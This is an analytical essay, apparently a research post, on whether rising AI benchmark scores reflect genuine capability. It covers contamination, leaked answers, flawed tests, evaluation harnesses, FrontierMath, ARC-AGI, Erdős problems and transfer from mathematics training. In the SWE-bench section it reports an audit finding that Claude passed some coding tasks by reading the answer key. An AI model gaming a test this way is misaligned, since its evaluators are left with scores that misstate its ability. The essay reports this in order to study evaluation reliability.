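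The copies came with worked solutions from a stronger teacher model, and Olmo 3's score on MuSR depended on which teacher was used. Olmo 3 reached 86 to 88 per cent after training on solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6 per cent, but only 81 to 83 per cent with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84 per cent. Olmo 3 seems to have learned its teacher's way of solving this kind of puzzle.

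Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains "shallow generalization" because they extend to new questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Unlike a model that reproduces leaked answers, this model answered the unseen half through skill and could solve similar mysteries outside the benchmark. But forecasters would be wrong to infer from skill at one kind of task that the model can do tasks nobody tested.

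There is stronger evidence that the MuSR gains are large than that they are narrow. Olmo 3 scored about 28 per cent on the related benchmark, True Detective, where guessing gets about 24 per cent. A test this far beyond a model's ability will often miss a real improvement. ZebraLogic's comparison benchmark consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

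For coding, the gain did carry over to another benchmark. Training on reworked MBPP problems raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks, from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent, a larger gain than on the unseen half of MBPP. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers suggested that the reworked solutions were varied enough to force the model to learn something broader. The increase is only a little over twice its standard error, so it needs replication. Still, coding matters most to many short-timeline forecasts, and it is the only field here where practice on a benchmark seems to have improved performance elsewhere.

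The researchers also tested a smaller amount, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworked MuSR mysteries. All three models they tried, Olmo 3 and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than when trained on the original 10,000 examples. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the version trained on the original examples got worse during training.

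They call this dose natural because each mystery had 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate they estimated for MBPP. But MBPP includes tasks like computing the volume of a sphere, which any large collection of code will contain many times. The same search found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows what soft contamination can do at that rate, but the real rate for most specialised benchmarks is probably much lower.

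All three models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The leading developers train on far more text, rewrite much of it to produce more training data, and buy or build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Soft contamination could therefore be more common at the frontier than in Olmo 3. However, a strong model has less to gain from it. Practice raised Olmo 3's MuSR score by about 21 points, but it could raise Claude Opus 4.5's by at most 8.4. The researchers warn against reading their results as debunking what language models can do.

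### The SWE-bench audits

The best evidence of leaks in leading models comes from SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives a model a description of a bug and the code from before a human programmer fixed it. The model succeeds if its change passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from an older one and stopped reporting scores on it in 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

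OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini needed only the task's identification code. The audit gives examples rather than a rate, so it shows that leaks exist but not how many tasks they affect.

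The audit also found that many of the tests could reject a correct repair. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and judged 59.4 per cent of them to have serious flaws. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In about a fifth, they checked for features that nobody had asked for.

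Flaws like these make models look worse than they are. The 59.4 per cent comes to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84 per cent. The record had risen slowly over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, partly because models were running out of tasks they could fairly pass. A reader could easily have taken this as a sign that coding ability was levelling off.

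Leaks matter most on these unfair tasks, because a model that has seen the original fix may know the name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the description did not require, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If leaks account for all 31 successes, they added about 6 points to its score. When models score close to the ceiling, 6 points is enough to make one look better than another. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. That is plausible for the last few points, but it has little bearing on the earlier rise, when models were still failing hundreds of tasks with sound tests.

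OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer leaks there and no model that could recite a complete fix. It withdrew this advice after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision put the share at 27 per cent, and a panel of engineers put it at 34 per cent.

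The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 30 per cent of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 70 per cent, so models must have passed many of the broken tasks. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. In 4 to 9 per cent of all tasks, depending on the review, the tests could accept an incomplete repair, which pushes scores up. On the other broken tasks, a model might have guessed an unstated requirement, inferred it from the surrounding code, or remembered the original change. The audit does not distinguish between these possibilities. There is therefore reason for some scepticism about Claude Fable 5's score of about 80 per cent, which the two-year scorecard of Situational Awareness cites as evidence of ability.

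Broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise. Scores rose by 57 points, and even the engineers judged only 34 per cent of the tasks to be broken, so at least 23 points must have come from the other tasks.

Answers can also leak during the test itself, which filtering the training data does not prevent. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports on an audit by Datacurve, which makes a newer coding benchmark called DeepSWE. The audit found that Claude had passed some tasks on existing benchmarks by reading the answer key.

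### Testing models on rewritten copies

Aschenbrenner answered the leak objection by arguing that AI companies need accurate measurements for their own research. OpenAI gave this some support by publishing two audits that discredited benchmarks on which its own models did well. But a company that wants to avoid leaks can still have accidental ones, and the first audit found them in an OpenAI model.

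The Scale AI analysis that Aschenbrenner cited is better support because it measured the effect of leaks. In 2024, Scale AI produced GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new school arithmetic problems matched to those in GSM8K by human solve rate, number of steps and size of answer. A model that relies on memorised problems should do worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

According to the summary in *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families showed a consistent gap. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems also tended to show larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. The leading families showed little or no gap. A gap could also arise because the new problems are harder in some way that the matching missed, so a small gap is easier to interpret than a large one.

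GSM1k is now old, and school arithmetic no longer challenges leading models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 preprint, reports newer results for coding agents on MaxxBench, for which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo made small changes to 89 tasks from DeepSWE. They changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the tests to match. For example, an agent might have to use lowercase file names. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 per cent on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent.

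These losses are much larger than those on GSM1k, and both models are recent. But familiarity may not explain the whole drop, because changing a task can also make it harder. Human programmers, or a model known never to have seen the originals, would be a useful comparison. Both agents also kept about four-fifths of their original scores, so most of their success did not depend on the exact tasks. The replication did not include the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them.

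*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looked for direct signs of recall. It gave four public base models, models not yet tuned to answer questions, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing. After answering, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with correct answers. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval this way, 80 per cent of GSM8K and 35 per cent of GPQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval, less than 1 per cent of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

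The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. MiMo-V2.5-Base, from Xiaomi, lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost about 1.4 each. This adjustment lowers ERNIE's score too much, because it could probably have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. Before the adjustment, ERNIE led the two models that lost least by about 5 to 7 points. If it is about as capable as they are, that lead is a better estimate of how much the leaks raised its score.

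### The level of a score and its trend

Leaks can raise a score by many points and still contribute little to its growth. Suppose that a model would solve a share *a* of the questions without help, and that a share *c* of the questions have leaked. If it remembers every leaked answer, and the leaks are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, then

score = a + c(1 − a).

Leaked questions inflate a model's score, but the inflation shrinks as the model improves, because a leaked answer only helps on a question that the model would otherwise get wrong. If 30 per cent of a benchmark has leaked, a model that could solve 20 per cent of it without leaked answers will score 44 per cent, and one that could solve 80 per cent will score 86 per cent. A constant amount of leakage therefore makes progress look slower than it is, in this case a gain of 42 points instead of 60.

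The small GSM1k gaps for leading models do not prove that their training data was clean, because a model that can already solve nearly every arithmetic problem gains almost nothing from having seen the answers.

For leaks to produce a rising trend, the share of leaked tasks has to grow quickly. If the best models' real ability on SWE-bench Pro had stayed at 20 per cent while the record rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, the leaked share would have had to increase from about 4 to about 75 per cent in eight months. The newest models would then score only about 20 per cent on properly rewritten tasks. On MaxxBench, which alters a different benchmark, the two models that lost 13 and 16 points still solved 62.5 and 68.0 per cent. This is not a direct test, but it makes leaks an unlikely explanation for most of the rise.

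Olmo 3 is a small example where the sources of a gain are easier to separate. Its ZebraLogic score was 18 per cent after the first stage of tuning, 28.4 per cent after the second and 32.9 per cent after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of test questions in the data for the second stage, which added 10.4 points. The reinforcement learning data contained about half of the test set, and they think this leak probably explains the 4.5 points gained in that stage.

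Leakage does grow in some cases. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. Some of the improvement between versions may therefore be recall. The best way to find out how much would be to test several generations of models on both the original benchmark and the same rewritten copy, and see whether the gap in scores widens.

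Soft contamination is harder to rule out as a cause of the trend. Training sets have become thousands of times larger since 2020, and the number of semantic duplicates in them has probably grown too. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that this growth accounts for part of the rise in reasoning scores. Testing a model on a rewritten copy of a benchmark may not reveal soft contamination, because a copy that preserves the logic of the original is itself a semantic duplicate. A model trained on thousands of similar problems would do well on both versions, as Olmo 3 did on both halves of MuSR.

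Spiesberger and colleagues concede that such practice can still be economically useful. If developers can supply training examples for most of the tasks in a job, a model might do much of that job without being able to handle unfamiliar problems. This gives less support to forecasts about AI research, where some of the most important problems are ones nobody has solved. A better test for those forecasts would use kinds of questions that the developers had no chance to practise on.

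## What do secret and newly written tests show?

Held-out tests and previously unsolved problems rule out leaked answers. Scores on both have risen quickly, which is the best evidence short-timeline forecasters have that the gains are real. It is weaker evidence that the gains are broad, because developers can still train models on the same type of question.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days. Epoch calls a set of 50 especially difficult problems Tier 4. When it released them in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the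 figure as 98 per cent.

OpenAI could see many of these problems, although the public could not. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. It also has the solutions to all but 50, for which Epoch agreed to hand over only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to announce the funding publicly. It was free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, but many of them did not know, and Epoch has admitted that it should have been more open with them.

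OpenAI's access to Tier 4 is narrower. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 non-public problems, with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely. If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28 than on the other 20, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the 28 and 55 per cent of the withheld problems. On the easier tiers, it solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. Similarly, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs came from the withheld set, where an even spread would have given three or four.

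Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4, which has 43 problems. Two of them are public and do not count, so Astra solved 40 of 41. It therefore failed at most one of the problems that Epoch withheld.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. GPT-5.4 Pro was tested on the old version, where it solved 18 of 48 problems, so some of the later rise in scores could be due to better problems rather than better models. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, it solved 18 of the remaining 29, or 62 per cent. Even on that generous assumption, Astra's score is about 35 points higher.

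A secret question can still have a published shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch allows models to look up papers, as a working mathematician would, so the solution was legitimate, but it took less original thought than the author had expected. FrontierMath also grades only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a correct answer based on a pattern it could not prove.

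### New papers and new vulnerabilities

Olympiad questions are easier to keep secret because they are written shortly before the contest. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Both scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own. The models had to write full proofs, so lucky guesses could not help them.

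The results rule out recall of the answers, but olympiads have a very stable format. Each exam draws on the same few areas of mathematics, and decades of past problems are available with solutions. Human contestants practise on these too, though none has time to work through them all. A gold medal therefore shows real skill at solving new problems of a familiar kind, but it doesn't show that a model can solve problems of an unfamiliar kind.

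In computer security, Astra scored much lower on a new test than on an older one. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent. OpenAI worried that the models' training data might have included these vulnerabilities, so it built a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post.

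That drop is several times larger than the ones on the rewritten coding tasks of MaxxBench. The new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so we cannot tell from one model's two scores how much of the 61 points came from familiarity. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on both versions would help. If Astra kept its lead on the new version, the improvement between the models was real, even if the old version exaggerated the skill of both. A score of 39 per cent on attacks that could not have been in the training data is still substantial.

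### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

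ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps others hidden. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set. The set is only semi-private because the puzzles pass through the developers' servers during the test, and a developer could in principle record them. ARC Prize reserves a fully private set for contestants' programs, which it runs offline.

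Leading models scored a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out. ARC Prize reported that the winner of the 2025 contest, which tightly limited entrants' computing budgets, scored 24 per cent on the private set at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on the semi-private set.

The leading models' scores then fell almost to zero on ARC-AGI-3, where the best at launch was 0.26 per cent (ARC Prize, 2026). By the end of July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 about 30 per cent. On 3 September Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

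The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took, so a player who wins slowly loses points, and these percentages are not shares of games solved. ARC Prize says that humans score 100 per cent because people can solve every game, but few individuals would score that high. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

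### Why Astra has two scores

On the day Astra came out, ARC Prize published a second result for it, 99.9 per cent. This run used the same model and hidden games as the first, but a different harness.

OpenAI had started the dispute over harnesses in July. Its models reason privately before acting, and ARC Prize's official harness discarded this reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and old material was summarised instead of deleted. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

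ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

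| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run this way because it wasted less work. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would struggle with these games too, however clever they were.

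Both scores are therefore legitimate, but they suit different purposes. The Standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, so 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with older results. The 99.9 per cent is a better estimate of what Astra can do for a customer, who gets the memory features by default. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent is still very large for two models released within a few months of each other.

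Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warning that Astra's records rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That does not fit ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter, which supplies memory but no advice about the games. A better reason for caution is that the harness may change when an ability seems to appear. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 using the company's own harness, compared with the model's official score of about 30 per cent. If this vendor's account of its own product is right, an older model could already play the games, and some of the sudden progress in September was progress in giving models memory.

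ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but declines to call it artificial general intelligence. Most work lacks the fixed rules and definite goals that ARC Prize acknowledges its games have.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems have no known answers that could leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, reviewed the 652 that were still open and picked ones that seemed difficult and interesting, where a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

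The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They had one attempt at each, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. Astra solved 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The fixed list and budget matter as much as the result. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Here the failures are public. At $300 an attempt and a success rate of 3 per cent, each solution costs about $10,000 on average, which is cheap for an important theorem if it doesn't matter which problem on the list gets solved.

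Astra solved more conjectures with larger budgets. In further attempts that also varied the setup, it solved five at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the others and solved none. Its results were more consistent on some conjectures than on others. It disproved one in all six attempts, for as little as $47, but solved each of two others in only one attempt in three.

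One of the five is Erdős's oldest problem, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra got the largest member down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if *n* is large enough. The successful runs cost $405 and $1,384, which is too much for the solution to count towards the benchmark score.

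The 3 per cent score looks surprisingly low next to Astra's near-perfect result on FrontierMath. Erdős's problems are harder because strong mathematicians have already failed to solve them, and the requirement to write proofs in Lean adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the standard Lean library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on. A model could find the right argument but exhaust its budget before writing it out. The score therefore probably underestimates mathematical ability, but it also shows that a model can saturate a test of problems with known answers and still fail at plenty of other mathematics.

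By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch lists these separately from the benchmark scores because they did not come from its own fixed-budget runs. They show that AI could solve far more of the list than Astra did in August. But without knowing the number of attempts and the cost, we can't infer much from them about how likely a model is to solve the next problem it is given.

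### How new were the ideas?

The 18-page proof concerned the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly distance 1 apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*. Erdős found an arrangement in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that if the maximum is written as a power of *n*, the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows.

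On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Its proof shows that the exponent can stay above 1 by a fixed amount, however many points there are. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that this amount can exceed 0.014. The advantage is negligible for any number of points one could draw, but the conjecture is about what happens as the number grows without limit.

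Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Fields medallist Timothy Gowers calling the result a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself". Bloom had criticised earlier claims about Erdős problems because many of those solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques. He made an exception for this result and two others, and he and Adamczewski called them a watershed.

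Others thought the ideas were less new than the conclusion. *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, a column from the Mathematical Association of America, argues that the model used strategies mathematicians had already explored and written about. The model's contribution was to suppose that Erdős was wrong and to put considerable effort into applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. The column adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

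These judgements are compatible. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that most solutions to open problems combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem can be solved by a small adjustment everyone had missed. Experts need time to decide which kind of solution they have, and they have not finished assessing Astra's. There is early evidence that Astra was not simply recalling solutions. Bloom's first look at the repeated solutions suggested that Astra had disproved one conjecture with three distinct arguments and proved another with three.

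For a forecast about automating research, it may not matter much whether the ideas were new, because much research applies known methods to questions that nobody had the patience or confidence to pursue. But each of these systems received a precise statement and only had to settle it. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark doesn't measure the ability to find the right question, which they note is often the harder part of mathematics. They cite Litt's remark that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much more difficult than proving it.

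### Practice on the format

Keeping a test question secret stops a model from memorising it, but the developer can still train the model on questions of the same type. Once ARC Prize announces a design, anyone can play the 25 public games, build thousands like them and use them for training. Critics suspect that developers do this, and developers have a motive. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores in their model documentation in 2025. Five AI companies also sponsor ARC-AGI-3.

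There is some direct evidence that a model was already familiar with a benchmark. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, it sent the grids as plain numbers and did not mention the benchmark, but the model's reasoning still referred to the colours that those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize thought that this helped the model, but could not say by how much.

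The forecasters reply that models have also beaten successive ARC designs, each faster than the last. The first lasted about five years. Gemini 3 Deep Think solved most of ARC-AGI-2 after 11 months, and Astra passed 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 after a little over five months. If models were only learning formats, each new format should set them back about as much as the one before.

However, developers can also get faster at learning formats. Few companies cared about ARC puzzles in 2019, but by 2026 every leading developer was watching for the next set and had the money to build practice material quickly. The five-month figure is also misleading, because ARC Prize released preview games for ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025. Counting from then, the third design lasted longer than the second.

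The critics can point out that models' scores fell almost to zero with each new design. Systems that had solved most of ARC-AGI-2 scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. But test designers keep the puzzles that current models fail, so a new test will start near zero even if models are improving generally. The harness also lowered scores, because it hid the models' own reasoning from them in a game that depends on learning over many turns.

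OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence against the critics. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent without retraining, so it already had much of the ability to play unfamiliar games, and the harness had hidden it. Astra's play also looks like more than a practised routine. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, and with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI could have taught it to do this with thousands of similar games. Even then it would have a real skill, as Olmo 3 did with murder mysteries, but it would be unclear how far that skill extends.

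The argument is weakest against the Erdős results. Developers certainly train on the "prove or disprove this statement" format too, but most of pure mathematics takes that form. A model that had learned only the format's conventions would not settle a question that had been open since 1931.

An unannounced test would distinguish the two explanations for ARC-AGI results better than another annual redesign. Someone would have to prepare a new kind of game in secret, choose the levels without checking which ones current models fail, and run existing models on it before announcing anything. Astra should keep most of its advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol if that advantage comes from a general skill at working out rules, but the two models should score about the same if it comes from practice on games made of coloured grids. Epoch AI has tried something similar with a game that it does not disclose.

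For a second comparison, which needs no new test, researchers could pair models with similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated without ARC results. In each pair, the developer would have trained one model before ARC-AGI-3 was announced and the other well after. Both would play ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness and the same access to their earlier reasoning. If the later models scored much higher, that would suggest they had practiced on the format. Similar scores would suggest that ARC-AGI-3 measures something the other benchmarks also measure.

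## Does training in one field improve ability in others?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs an automatic way to check answers, which is available in mathematics and programming but not in most jobs. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says that AI companies have put more work into coding than into any other skill. Coding models sell well, and the companies want to automate their own research. A forecast that AI will soon do most cognitive work therefore depends heavily on transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

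Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to the ones trained on, such as writing programs in a new language or solving a new kind of puzzle. Far transfer is when training on work with checkable answers improves work that depends on judgement, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. There is good evidence for near transfer and much less for far transfer.

### Training a model on mathematics alone

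The cleanest way to measure transfer is to train a model in one field and test it in others before and after the training. Huan, Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer to a math problem was correct. They trained another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems, using only solutions that reached the right answer.

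| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
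| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics and science, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning also improved at programming. The copy trained by imitation became far worse at following instructions and at ordinary language tasks. A second imitation run, on solutions written without long reasoning, improved the model's mathematics less and also made it worse at other tasks.

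Some of the gains in the last column are probably not gains in reasoning. Both methods raised the planning score from about 11 per cent to over 65 per cent, and a jump that large suggests that the original model often failed to give its answer in a form the grader could read. This affects the summary measure that Huan and colleagues use, which is

transferability index = average relative gain on other tasks ÷ average relative gain on mathematics.

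A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so a benchmark with a very low starting score dominates the average. ACPBench accounts for almost nine-tenths of the reinforcement-learning model's relative gain on other reasoning tasks, and CoQA for about the same share of its gain on everyday language tasks. The rises of 11 points in programming and 15 points in science are better evidence of transfer.

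*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much answer format can affect scores. A model learned to produce counterexamples to mathematical claims, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13 to 55 per cent after imitation and to 65 per cent after reinforcement learning. The original model scored so low largely because it did not follow the answer template, which it learned during imitation. The paper therefore attributes the transfer to reinforcement learning, which added 10 points.

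### Why the two methods spread differently

Imitation raises the probability of every word in the teacher's solution, including phrasing that has nothing to do with getting the answer right. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful solutions more likely. The model might have written those solutions anyway, so its behaviour on other tasks should change less than under imitation.

Huan and colleagues found some support for this. Imitation moved the model's word probabilities further from their original values than reinforcement learning did, on both mathematics and other tasks. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed many words irrelevant to the problem. However, their measure of drift in the model's internal activity fits less well. On everyday language tasks the two copies drifted almost equally far,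 by 36.9 and 38.2 units, yet the reinforcement-learning copy averaged 53 per cent on those tasks and the imitation copy 21 per cent.

Imitation gave even worse results in a later experiment. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model from the same family, on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions. The model's score fell from 71.6 to 65.8 per cent on MATH500 and from 43.4 to 10.1 per cent on GPQA. Guessing would get about 25 per cent on GPQA, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

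These results are also relevant to the leaked-question experiments of Spiesberger and colleagues, in which training Olmo 3 on murder mysteries did not help it on a related benchmark. Olmo 3 was trained to imitate a teacher's solutions, and reinforcement learning on the same mysteries might have produced broader gains.

### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Yin and colleagues also compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, using a rule to check its final answers. They trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. These have no answer key, so a reward model trained on human preferences scored each reply.

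| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Mathematics, answers checked (%) | Chat, replies scored by reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although the training problems included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, which is further from mathematics than programming is. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares the model's replies with those of another model, mathematics training produced 45 per cent of the gain that came from training on chat directly. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, it produced 71 per cent.

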